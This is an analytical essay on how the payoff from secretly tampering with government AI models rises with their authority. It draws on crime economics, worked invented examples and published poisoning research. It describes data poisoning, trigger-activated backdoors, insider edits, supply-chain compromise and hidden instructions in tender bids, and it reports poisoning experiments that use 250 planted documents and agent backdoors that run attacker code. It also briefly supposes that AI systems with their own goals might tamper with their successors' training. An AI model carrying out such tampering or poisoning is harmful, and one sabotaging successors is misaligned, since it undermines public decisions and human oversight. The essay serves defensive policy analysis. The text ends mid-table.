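# How the incentive to tamper with an AI model grows with the authority it is given

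## What does a government hand over when a model decides?

Government agencies decide who receives a benefit, which company wins a contract, how much tax a household owes and whether a shop may keep trading. Officials have long used software for parts of this work. Many agencies now also use artificial intelligence (AI) models, programs that learn their behaviour from large amounts of example data instead of following a programmer's rules. Newer systems, called agentic AI, carry out a series of steps toward a goal. An AI agent can read a licence application, look up records in another agency's database and issue the licence.

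At that last step the output becomes a binding decision, meaning an official decision that takes legal or financial effect unless someone acts to reverse it. Binding decisions are worth money to the people they concern, and some of those people have always tried to buy or influence them. Bribing an official buys the decisions that official handles, but secretly changing a model can influence every decision it makes until somebody notices. A government deciding how much to delegate therefore needs to know how fast the profit from such a change grows with the model's authority, and whether the attacker's costs and risk of detection grow too.

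### A ladder of authority

Four levels of authority cover most public-sector uses of AI. They differ in what has to happen before a model's output takes effect.

At the lowest level of authority, the model drafts text or looks things up, and a person uses the result in their own work. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) launched such a system, the Customer Happiness AI Agent, in May 2026. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, it gives service staff quick access to information so they can answer the public faster.

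At the next level of authority, the model recommends an outcome and an official adopts or rejects it. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges may consider the score at sentencing but may not let it determine the sentence.

On the third rung, the software decides unless someone overrules it. Since 2017, Section 155 of Germany's Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to issue assessments entirely by machine when nothing in the case calls for an official's attention. The assessment binds the taxpayer, who has one month to object.

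On the top rung, the model's decision is final because nobody can overrule it, or nobody can do so in time to matter. Few decisions are final in law, since most administrative decisions can be appealed or taken to court, but some are final in practice. An executive at a company that supplies AI to the UAE government cited ambulance routing to The National (2026) as an example of what agents might optimise. If an ambulance takes the wrong road, an appeal cannot recover the minutes the patient loses.

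The ladder measures how much authority a system has, not how sophisticated it is. In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, published a working paper with a different set of four levels, which describe how far a system acts without direct human involvement. According to PPC Land, the paper distinguishes this autonomy from agency, the capacity to form goals and adapt a strategy. Its example is a thermostat, which operates independently without reasoning about goals. A tax program that is just as rigid can hold more authority than a very capable assistant whose drafts an official rewrites.

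A model's authority in practice may also differ from its authority on paper. Its effective authority is the share of its outputs that take effect unchanged. Suppose a model recommends an outcome in 1,000 benefit claims and officials sign 980 of the recommendations as they stand. Its effective authority is 98%, although formally it decides nothing. This percentage doesn't show why the officials signed. They may have checked each case and agreed, in which case they might well reject a corrupted recommendation, or they may have signed out of habit. Only a test with planted errors can show which.

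Four other things increase a model's authority. The first is the value of each decision. A construction contract can be worth millions, while a trade-licence renewal is worth far less. The second is the number of decisions, which can make up for a low value. The company that spoke to The National says it handles two million decisions a day within the UAE government, though this is a vendor's count and may include steps as small as routing a document. At that volume, an attacker who altered one decision in 10,000 would alter 200 a day, or 73,000 a year. Reviewing each decision for one minute would take about 4,200 officials working eight hours a day.

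Reversibility matters because an attacker keeps the gain from a decision that is hard to undo, even after the tampering is discovered. An agency can revoke a licence the following week, but it will have more trouble recovering money that a contractor has already spent or cancelling a contract for a half-built bridge. The last factor is how many agencies use the same model. If ten ministries share one system, an attacker may be able to reach all of them with a single change instead of having to tamper with ten systems.

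### Tampering and its three routes

Tampering is a secret, unauthorized change to a model, its data, its instructions or its software, made to alter its decisions. Because it is secret, voters and courts cannot respond to it as they can to an open change of policy, such as a minister ordering a procurement model to favour small firms. The change may be a general bias, such as adding a few points to one company's score in every tender. It may also be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a model could score every tender normally unless a bid contains a certain odd phrase in its delivery schedule. A more ambitious attacker might try to give the model a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular person's or organization's interests across many kinds of task.

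Data poisoning is tampering with a model by planting material in the data it learns from. Models usually learn first from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, and then from smaller sets of examples for a particular job, such as past tenders with the marks human evaluators gave them. To build the backdoor just described, an attacker would plant examples that pair the odd phrase with high marks. Training then writes the association into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. An outsider can attempt this without access to a government computer, but doesn't control the rest of the training and may not learn whether the attempt worked.

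Insiders can tamper with the model more directly. An insider is a person with legitimate access to the model, its data or its operation, such as an engineer who trains it or an administrator who can edit its settings. Insiders could swap the file that holds the weights, or lower the score an application needs to pass. With many current systems, they would only need to add a sentence to the standing instructions that the model receives with every case. They can also test whether the change works, and some can edit the logs that would reveal it.

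The third route is a supply-chain compromise, in which the tampering enters through a component obtained from someone else, such as a base model, a dataset or a software package. Few agencies train a large model from scratch. A ministry might license a general model from one company, pay a second to adapt it, and run it on a third company's servers using many free software packages. A corrupted component arrives as an ordinary delivery or update, and the ministry's own staff install it. The routes can overlap, because an insider at the model developer who tampers with the model also creates a supply-chain compromise for every government that buys it.

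Two other problems resemble tampering but call for different remedies. The first is that applicants learn what a model rewards. A bidder may notice that the model gives high marks to proposals that mention risk registers, and describe its own real risk register at length. The description is true and the model is unchanged. The bidder has influenced one file, and rivals can copy the trick as soon as they hear of it. By contrast, hiding text in a bid that commands the model to award full marks is tampering, because it slips an unauthorized instruction into the process, though it affects only one case.

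Models and simpler programs can also go wrong without an attacker. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly over fortnights, treated the averages as actual earnings and raised debts against people whose real earnings had varied. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Robodebt did great harm on the third rung of the ladder, where debts stood unless recipients disproved them. Its untargeted errors affected people with irregular income, and there were enough of them for lawyers and journalists to see the pattern. An attacker could alter only a few chosen decisions, which would make the pattern harder to see.

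### What governments had delegated by late 2026

The UAE has made the most sweeping commitment. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The government's statement, published by the Dubai Media Office as *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The OECD's monitor of AI incidents logged the plan that month as *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) and classed it as a hazard rather than an incident because the deployment had not yet happened.

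Fifty per cent of services and operations is a count of activities. It could consist largely of appointment bookings and address changes, or it could include every tender and tax audit, which would give agents far more authority. The government's published descriptions of what agents may decide do not settle this. In May the Cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase. The Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* summarises the list as services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, which identifies the users but not what an agent may decide alone. In September the UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), on its official portal, described systems that "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks", again without listing the decisions.

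UAE officials have stressed human control. Deputy minister Huda Al Hashimi summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables" when more than 100 federal officials met in August to start work on the project's strategy, as ANI reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) describes agents gaining autonomy in execution and coordination while officials keep their judgment over "consequential matters". Someone still has to decide which matters are consequential. Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026), a French summary of a trade-press article, noted in August that the UAE had yet to publish its rules for sorting tasks, and that no government had published a reliable method for separating what a system may do alone from what it may only recommend.

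The federal agents launched so far appear to have less authority than the April wording suggests. Besides the customer-service agent, the first group included agents that support procurement teams, help to verify data and review tax filings, and manage IT services, according to the Dubai Media Office. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was also running about 140 AI assistants by May, as Aletihad reported in *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). These systems are in use, but according to the official descriptions, most of them assist staff.

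Several features of the programme could give agents more effective authority without any change in the formal rules. The government will assess ministers and heads of agencies on how quickly they adopt the technology, according to the Dubai Media Office's original announcement. Aletihad reports that the project also aims to make complex decisions ten times as fast. Officials under that pressure have little reason to spend long checking an agent's recommendation. Aletihad also lists procurement and internal audit among the functions that a single workstream is to move to agents. If both came to depend on the same model, one act of tampering could corrupt a contract award and the audit meant to check it.

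In late November the UAE Cabinet approved a national strategy and a platform called FedAI that lets agencies share AI tools and reduce their development costs (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). Its first 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, and ministries can run agents on it without each building a separate system (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026). The strategy calls for at least 90% of the models and systems to run inside secure government infrastructure, which should make outside intrusion harder but offers less protection against a component that was corrupt before the government installed it.

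The public will use these systems through Mira, a digital assistant that the Cabinet has made the only platform for federal services, according to Sky News Arabia's *Cabinet Approves "Mira", the Government Personal Assistant* (2026, in Arabic). Mira opens in March 2027, but the industry ministry has already announced links to 19 of its services and a cut in processing time from five days to five minutes, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Agentic AI cuts UAE industrial service processing to five minutes*. Five minutes would give an official time for a glance at most, so if the ministry achieves that figure in ordinary use, those services will probably sit on the third rung regardless of their rules.

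Individual emirates have moved separately from the federal government. Ajman, one of the smaller ones, announced in July that it had completed the country's first trade-licence renewal by agentic AI, according to Al Bayan's *Ajman Launches Government Services Without an Interface* (2026, in Arabic). That renewal shows that the process works from end to end, but not whether a person approved it or how many have followed. By the end of October, Emirates 24|7's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) cited Ajman's renewals and systems in Abu Dhabi and Dubai as evidence of a shift from answering questions to performing tasks. Much of Dubai's own plan was at an earlier stage. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) describes a programme that will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33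 government bodies.

Officials in other countries see the same change. *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026 by an OECD working group of government officials, describes a move from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries but no longer directing each step. The group's members, who wrote in their own names and not for the OECD, share the view that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The paper does not spell out the implication for tampering, which is that once a few lines of goals and limits govern thousands of cases, anyone who can quietly edit those lines holds a good deal of power. According to the Canadian government's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the ability to act brings risks beyond those of text-generating AI and requires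 stronger oversight and auditability.

None of this is a count of binding decisions, and an AI system's title is a poor guide to whether it makes them. Albania, for example, gave one the rank of minister for public tenders in 2025. Routine uses provide clearer cases of delegation. The Kansas Department of Labor, which handles unemployment claims, replaced a system from the 1970s with an AI-enabled one. Machines there now carry out "auto-adjudication" while staff take the cases that need human judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). That places the routine claims on the third rung. However, auto-adjudication can mean fixed eligibility rules as easily as a learned model, so Kansas is stronger evidence of delegation to software in general than to AI.

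The same is true of the German tax assessments, for which the law requires only that the process be automatic. However, under section 88 of the Fiscal Code, the risk-management software that sorts tax returns must send a sufficient number of them, picked at random, to officials for a full examination. The section also forbids publishing the software's details where disclosure could endanger even-handed and lawful taxation. A taxpayer who wants to evade the software therefore cannot look up how it sorts returns, and someone who had secretly altered it could not be sure that a favoured return would escape examination by an official.

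## Why would the gain from tampering rise with authority?

Any company that bids for public contracts would profit if the scoring model favoured it, yet few will try to arrange that. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) gives economists' standard explanation of why only some people break the law for gain. It assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. People become criminals, on this account, because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, though the theory doesn't assume that they calculate quickly or perfectly. Becker meant it to cover tax evasion and other white-collar crime as well as burglary. It suits tampering fairly well, since an attacker has to plan and spend money before gaining anything.

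For an attacker who wants money, the calculation looks like this:

**expected net gain = p·s·n·v − C − d·F**

- **p** is the chance that the attack works, so that the altered model produces the outputs the attacker wants.
- **s** is the model's effective authority, written as a fraction between 0 and 1.
- **n** is the number of decisions the attacker steers.
- **v** is the attacker's profit from each steered decision that takes effect.
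- **C** is the cost of carrying out the attack.
- **d** is the chance that investigators catch the attacker.
- **F** is the penalty, expressed in money.

The terms p, s, n and v are multiplied because a steered decision benefits the attacker only if the attack works and the output survives review. The cost C is subtracted whether or not the attack works. Becker's formula has the same structure. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment, U converts money into satisfaction and p is the chance of conviction, which corresponds to d in the tampering formula. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf.

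The tampering formula simplifies by treating s as the same for every output, although officials might balk at a strange one. It also assumes that attackers keep their profits after they are caught, which a government that can cancel contracts or seize money would try to prevent.

### An invented example

Suppose a city uses a model to score tenders. A supplier considers paying someone to plant a backdoor that would favour its bids in 10 of them, each worth €37,500 in profit. The attack costs €60,000 and has an even chance of working. The supplier has a 20% chance of being caught, which would cost it €300,000 in fines and lost business. These figures are hypothetical.

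The attack costs €60,000 and the expected penalty is another €60,000 (20% of €300,000), so the attack is profitable only if the supplier's expected gain is more than €120,000. That gain depends on how much authority the model has.

| Situation | s | n | Expected gain before costs | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials adopt 40% of the model's scores | 0.40 | 10 | €75,000 | −€45,000 |
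| Officials adopt 64% | 0.64 | 10 | €120,000 | €0 |
| Officials adopt 98% | 0.98 | 10 | €183,750 | €63,750 |
| The scores decide | 1.00 | 10 | €187,500 | €67,500 |
| 20 cities share the model, and officials adopt 40% | 0.40 | 200 | €1,500,000 | €1,380,000 |
| 20 cities share the model, and the scores decide | 1.00 | 200 | €3,750,000 | €3,630,000 |

The gain before costs rises in direct proportion to authority, but the net gain does not, because the costs are fixed. Below an effective authority of 64%, the attack loses money, so a supplier who weighs the costs and gains would not tamper with the model. Just above that point, small increases in authority raise the expected profit by a large proportion. Going from 70% to 100%, for example, raises it sixfold, from €11,250 to €67,500. When the gain is much larger than the costs, as it is with 20 cities, profit grows roughly in proportion to authority.

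In this example, the incentive to tamper depends more on officials' habits than on formal rules. If officials already adopt 98% of the scores, making the scores binding adds only €3,750 to the supplier's expected profit. Most of the incentive arose earlier, as officials came to reject fewer scores. A city could therefore keep its officials formally in charge and still make its model worth tampering with.

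Sharing the model across cities has a much larger effect than removing the officials. With 20 cities on one system, the attack yields an expected €1.38 million even if officials reject 60% of the scores. Delegation often increases several terms at once, because an agency that trusts a model tends to give it more cases and more valuable ones, and other agencies then want to use it. Going from one city where officials adopt 40% of the scores to 20 cities where every score takes effect automatically multiplies the gain before costs by 50.

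The €3.63 million is probably more than a real supplier could collect. A company that builds playgrounds can't build 200 of them at once, and it would steer the most profitable tenders first. Becker expected such diminishing gains as offenders committed more offences. The attacker could collect more by selling favourable scores to other companies, but each additional customer would make exposure more likely.

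### Does delegation make the attack dearer or riskier?

The incentive would stop growing if C and d·F rose as fast as the gain. With bribery, they partly keep pace. Suppose the supplier instead bribed one official in each of the 20 cities. It would pay 20 bribes, and if each official had an independent 5% chance of exposing the scheme, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Tampering with a shared model requires only one successful change, however many cities use it, and needn't involve more accomplices as cities are added.

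How much work an attack takes depends mainly on how the attacker gets in. If a ministry lets a model choose contract winners instead of only recommending them, and changes nothing else, an attacker has to do the same work as before. The attacker may have done that work already. A backdoor planted in a model that only drafts letters is worth little at the time, but it becomes valuable, with no further work by the attacker, if the ministry later puts the same model in charge of contracts. An agency that adds protection only when it gives a model more authority may therefore be too late.

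Governments can protect important systems better, but researchers disagree about how much that will help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says some researchers believe that security measures will be enough to protect AI systems from tampering. It also describes attacks on AI systems as particularly serious when those systems are part of sensitive workflows. These views can both be right, because security could make most attacks fail and still leave a few that gain the attacker a great deal. Experiments on poisoned models give some idea of the resources an attack takes today, but they can't establish what one would take against a ministry that has prepared for it.

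Greater authority could make tampering easier or harder to detect. Steering more decisions leaves more evidence for anyone who examines them, but delegation also removes people who might have noticed the tampering. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) compares handing work to software agents with handing it to colleagues. Investigators can question and punish a colleague who signs off on a change, whereas an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility. Organisations also designed their meetings, sign-offs and audits for the pace of human work, which agents exceed. And people often say when they are unsure, while current AI systems sound much the same whether or not they have good grounds. The paper doesn't claim that delegating to humans is safe, since insider threats are an old problem. But the comparison gives reasons to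 expect d to fall when an agency automates a decision without replacing the scrutiny this removes.

Research on corruption suggests the same. The economist Robert Klitgaard summed up corruption as monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. In *International Cooperation Against Corruption* (1998), he called it "a crime of calculation, not passion" and expected many officials to take bribes when the bribes are large and both the risk of being caught and the penalty are small. He meant the formula to help reformers find and fix weak systems instead of relying on better morals.

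A shared procurement model increases monopoly, because every bidder must go through it. If it applies the same criteria to every bid, a clerk has no discretion to favour a friend, which helps where clerks take bribes. But somebody still chooses the criteria, the training examples and the instructions, and anyone who can change them secretly has more discretion than any clerk had. Accountability then depends on whether anyone can trace such a change to a person.

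Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"* calls the formula "affirmatively misleading" and therefore dangerous. At the least, it shouldn't be read as arithmetic, because monopoly and accountability have no common unit. It can't show, for example, whether a ministry that doubles its model's caseload needs twice as many auditors. It works better as a list of factors to check. The tampering formula can at least produce a break-even point, but only if someone can estimate its terms.

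### How much protection is enough?

To make the attack unprofitable, C + d·F has to be at least as large as p·s·n·v. In the 20-city example where the scores decide the outcome, the government could make the attack 61.5 times as expensive, at €3.69 million, or keep the 20% chance of detection and raise the penalty from €300,000 to €18.45 million. Better detection alone would not be enough. Even if investigators were certain to catch the supplier, a €300,000 penalty would leave an expected profit of €3.39 million unless the government also took back the gains.

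Becker's work helps explain why governments may nevertheless turn to penalties first. For an offender indifferent to risk, doubling the chance of conviction deters exactly as much as doubling the punishment. But catching more offenders requires more police and courts, so Becker saw steady political pressure to spend less on detection and punish harshly instead. With tampering, penalties soon reach their limits, because a company can't pay more than it owns and an attacker in a country that refuses to cooperate may pay nothing. Many people with judicial experience also think that the chance of punishment matters more than its size, though in Becker's model that is true only of offenders who like taking risks.

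*Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2025) examines how Bitcoin, a digital currency, can be secured without any legal deterrent. Anonymous participants called miners maintain its transaction record by competing to do computational work, and someone who controlled most of that work could rewrite recent transactions. To deter this, the system must continuously pay honest miners enough that outdoing them would cost an attacker more than the attack would bring in. Budish put those payments at about $36 million a day in recent years, and they have to rise in proportion to what an attacker could steal. Chicago Booth's *Battle around a blockchain* explains that if that amount grows a thousandfold, the cost of security must too.

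Budish contrasts this with an ordinary bank. A robber has to overcome the guards and then the police they call, and he also risks prison. The same police can protect many banks as long as robbers don't attack them all at once, and the same courts can deter many robbers they never have to try. Society's largely fixed spending on police and courts therefore protects a large amount of activity. A bank that had to rely on guards alone would need more of them every time it took in more money.

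A government that delegates decisions to a model gets the economies of scale that Budish describes if its auditors have a good chance of finding tampering and its courts can reach the people responsible. If it can't detect tampering, or can't identify or reach the attacker, the expected penalty d·F is close to zero. Then only the cost of the attack deters tampering, so that cost must rise in proportion to the model's authority.

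The government's security budget doesn't necessarily have to rise equally fast. In Bitcoin the attacker's cost is closely linked to the defenders' spending, because the attacker has to do more computation than the honest miners. A ministry may have cheap ways to add a lot to C. For example, requiring two people to approve every change to a model costs little and could force an attacker to corrupt a second employee. But a government can't count on finding new cheap measures each time it expands the model's authority.

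Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculated how much a company should spend to protect itself against a security breach. The company's expected loss is the size of the loss from a breach, times the chance of an attack, times the chance that the attack succeeds. Spending on security lowers the chance of success, but each additional euro helps less than the one before, so the company should stop when another euro would prevent less than a euro of expected loss. For two broad classes of function relating spending to the chance of a breach, the right amount to spend never exceeds 37% of the expected loss and is usually far lower.

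Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each steered contract in the 20 cities costs the public €50,000 in higher prices and poorer work. A successful attack on 200 tenders would then cost the public €10 million. With a 10% chance that someone attacks and a 50% chance that the attack succeeds, the expected loss is €500,000, and the 37% ceiling would be €185,000.

The procurement agency may calculate a much smaller expected loss, because Gordon and Loeb count only the loss to the organisation that pays for the security. Suppose a tenth of the damage falls on the agency's own budget, while residents and the honest bidders who should have won bear the rest. An agency that considered only its own budget would calculate an expected loss of €50,000 and spend at most €18,500 on security. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the US president's Council of Economic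 Advisers warned of the same problem in business, where a company can rationally spend less on security than would be best for society when others bear part of the harm from cyberattacks. Public agencies are supposed to consider the public's losses, but a department head with a fixed budget feels losses to that budget more than losses to the public.

A ministry shouldn't use the 37% figure as a spending rule, because Gordon and Loeb exclude "national/public assets" and other cases where the loss could be catastrophic. They also assume that the organisation can't influence the chance of an attack, but a government that delegates decisions to a model raises that chance by making a successful attack more valuable. If doubling a model's authority doubled both the damage from a successful attack and the chance that someone tried, the expected loss would quadruple. The budget worth spending on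 protection could then grow faster than the authority, at least until attacks became so likely that their chance couldn't rise much further.

Another of their results, which fits government better, is that some information is so vulnerable that protecting it costs more than the protection is worth. A company may do better to spend its money elsewhere. A ministry in that position can also give the model less to decide, which reduces both the possible loss and attackers' incentive to tamper with the model.

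### Who would do it for money?

So far the argument has assumed that someone wants to tamper with a model for profit. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this, and doesn't count criminals who want money among the main threats. The study concerns attacks on the most advanced general-purpose models, mainly as a threat to US national security. It agrees that the incentive to tamper grows as models become more capable and governments use them more. For example, it says that if North Korea learned the US government was using AI agents to speed up its paperwork, it would have a strong incentive to backdoor them.

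The paper rates nation-states as the most likely attackers. States have large budgets and skilled teams, and some have already sabotaged industrial and nuclear facilities, although exposure could bring sanctions or retaliation. Insiders are rated moderately likely to tamper, motivated by ideology, foreign recruitment or personal grievances. Terrorist groups are also rated moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed than a state. The last category is AI systems that have developed goals of their own and might tamper with the training of their successors. According to the paper, current models probably lack the ability to do this, but future ones may have it.

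Banerjee and Aarne leave out financially motivated groups because tampering is technically demanding and pays badly compared with ransomware or data theft. They do consider that it might pay if investment funds relied on a language model for trading signals. An attacker could make the model's signals for one share too favorable, buy that share first and sell after the price rose. Banerjee and Aarne find this scheme unattractive because nobody can predict how much the model will influence trades, regulators watch for unusual trading, the attacker has to time the purchases correctly, and simpler financial crimes require far less technical effort.

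Several of those obstacles shrink when a model awards contracts. A binding award goes to the winner the model selects, while a trading signal may not move the price. Governments announce tender deadlines in advance, so the attack is easy to time. The money arrives as payment for an ordinary invoice, whereas a ransomware gang has to collect and launder a ransom. The attack is still technically difficult unless someone who already works on the system helps.

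Contract fraud is also easier to trace than ransomware, because the winner of a public contract is on record, with an address and usually a bank account in the country. A foreign gang could hardly submit 10 bids for roadworks without setting up or recruiting a real company, and investigators who found the backdoor would know whose bids it favoured. Banerjee and Aarne are therefore probably right about professional cybercriminals, who have easier ways to make money.

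Becker's test compares an offence with the offender's alternatives, and a dishonest contractor's alternative to rigging a tender may be losing it. The contractor already has a registered company, knows how the tenders work and may know people inside the agency. It doesn't need to write malicious code if it can pay an administrator or a supplier's engineer to tamper with the model. Banerjee and Aarne's list of insider motives includes foreign recruitment but not an ordinary bribe from a bidder. For a model that awards contracts, such a bribe should rank near the top of the list.

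Some designers of systems that allocate public money already plan for attackers of this kind. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers applicants who hide instructions to the model in their proposals, insiders who alter scores before anyone records them, and people who deliberately substitute a different model or scoring guide. It also considers someone removing the passages that would lower a proposal's score before the model reads it. Any of these attacks could bring an applicant money. The designers thought them worth guarding against, but the list isn't evidence that anyone has carried them out.

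The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors, also describes an economic incentive to plant them, and links it to projected worldwide AI investment of nearly $200 billion a year. That figure is a poor measure of the incentive, because what companies spend on AI doesn't show how much an attacker could gain by tampering with it. A ministry could get a better estimate by adding up the value of the contracts, permits and payments that its model can decide, then estimating what share of that value a favoured party would keep as profit.

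### When more authority doesn't mean more gain

An attacker gains less from tampering with a model that shares its authority with others. At a Carter Center conference on corruption, Klitgaard described competition as less vulnerable than monopoly (Klitgaard, in *Remarks By Robert Klitgaard at the Carter Center Conference*). Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy models from several developers and have employees use them to check each other's work. If a bid in the one-city example wins only when two independent models both rank it first, the supplier has to corrupt both, which costs €120,000 and has a 25% chance of working. Even if the risk of getting caught stays the same, the supplier's expected profit of €67,500 becomes an expected loss of €86,250.

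Two models aren't enough to deter tampering when the potential gain is large. Across 20 cities, the same supplier would still expect to make about €1.7 million from tampering. The calculation also assumes that the models fail independently. If both developers had adapted the same base model, or if one engineer could change both systems, the second model would add much less protection.

Authority can also be split by territory. If each of the 20 cities ran its own separately built model, an attacker would need 20 attacks, each with its own risk. If officials adopted 40% of the scores, each attack would lose €45,000, so a calculating attacker would leave all 20 cities alone. With the same officials and a shared model, the expected gain from one attack would be €1.38 million. Separate systems cost more to build and maintain, and small cities may protect theirs badly, so separation is better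 only if attacking a single city stays expensive.

Reversing wrong decisions quickly lowers the gain from each one. Suppose the contracts in the one-city example run for two years and the profit accrues evenly. After three months, a routine check finds the wrongly awarded contracts and they are cancelled, though nobody finds out who tampered with the model. The supplier keeps an eighth of the profit and loses about €97,000 overall. With 20 cities, it would still gain about €349,000. Reversal therefore has to be fast relative to how quickly the attacker collects the profit, and it has to be faster when the model makes more decisions. It doesn't help if nobody notices that an award was wrong.

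The formula may measure the wrong thing for attackers who want something other than money. Becker counted income as "monetary plus psychic", so v could in principle include revenge or a military advantage, but nobody can put a reliable price on those. Such an attacker may also not care how many decisions the model makes. A foreign intelligence service might care about a single residence permit. It might also prefer to tamper with a model that has no formal authority. Banerjee and Aarne worry about AI tools that consistently underestimate an adversary, and those tools only inform intelligence analysts. An attacker who wants to discredit a government might even hope the public discovers the tampering. A higher chance of discovery could then make the attack more attractive, as long as the attacker stays anonymous or out of reach.

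## How much does it cost to poison a model?

The supplier in the invented example paid €60,000 for its attack, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Researchers have poisoned models they trained themselves and measured part of what a real outsider would need. Their results help show whether C, the cost term in the payoff formula, rises with a model's authority.

The cost of poisoning a model's training data depends on the behaviour the attacker wants, the developer's filters and how much clean training follows. It doesn't automatically rise with the authority the model is given, because an outsider usually has to plant the material before the developer trains the model, which may be long before any ministry decides how to use it.

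### Buying a share of the training data

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, on enormous collections of text. Until recently, research on poisoning this stage assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models learn from more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned text to compromise them. At 0.1%, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 260 million poisoned tokens, and poisoning one trained on 10 trillion would take 10 billion. If this were right, the cost of poisoning a model would rise with its authority after all, though indirectly, because governments are likely to give the most important decisions to the most capable models.

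Controlling a small percentage of a training dataset could still be cheap. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets published as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloaded the images afresh. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone who bought them could have supplied different images. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each of which has hundreds of millions of images. The researchers then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and the model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

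Their second attack exploited the predictable schedule on which Wikipedia publishes copies of itself. Someone who added false text to an article just before Wikipedia made a copy could get that text into the copy, even if editors removed it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, which matters to governments that work in smaller languages.

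These prices are out of date. Six of the ten collections have since added digital fingerprints that let users check whether an image has changed. The researchers looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none.

### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the percentage assumption. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained larger models on more text, as is normal practice, so the largest got over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model's training data also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

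Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the text. For a backdoor this simple, poisoning a more capable model takes no more documents. It may even be easier, since a developer who collects more of the web gives an attacker more places to plant text.

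The team also studied how long a backdoor lasts. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. They then trained the model to answer in English even when the question was in German, to imitate the safety training that developers give their models. This reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that they had poisoned at a later stage of training, 100 examples of such corrective training cut the success rate to below 30%.

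That is encouraging, but the corrective examples targeted exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know that a model favours a certain bidder has no reason to write examples correcting it. The study also didn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic versions of the later training stages. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

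### Can a backdoor survive later training?

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour through every stage of training. The planted behaviour was to write a command that would download a program from the attacker's server and run it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. All the later training was clean, and it turned the models into small AI agents by teaching them to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and complete tasks by writing computer commands.

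One of the two triggers was a string of rare characters. The other was ordinary text, a file path that contained a company's name. The poison also came in two forms. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, while others stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose. The prose worked far better. With the ordinary trigger and the prose documents, the finished agents produced the malicious command this often:

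| Parameters | At least once in 32 tries | Range across three training runs | On a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
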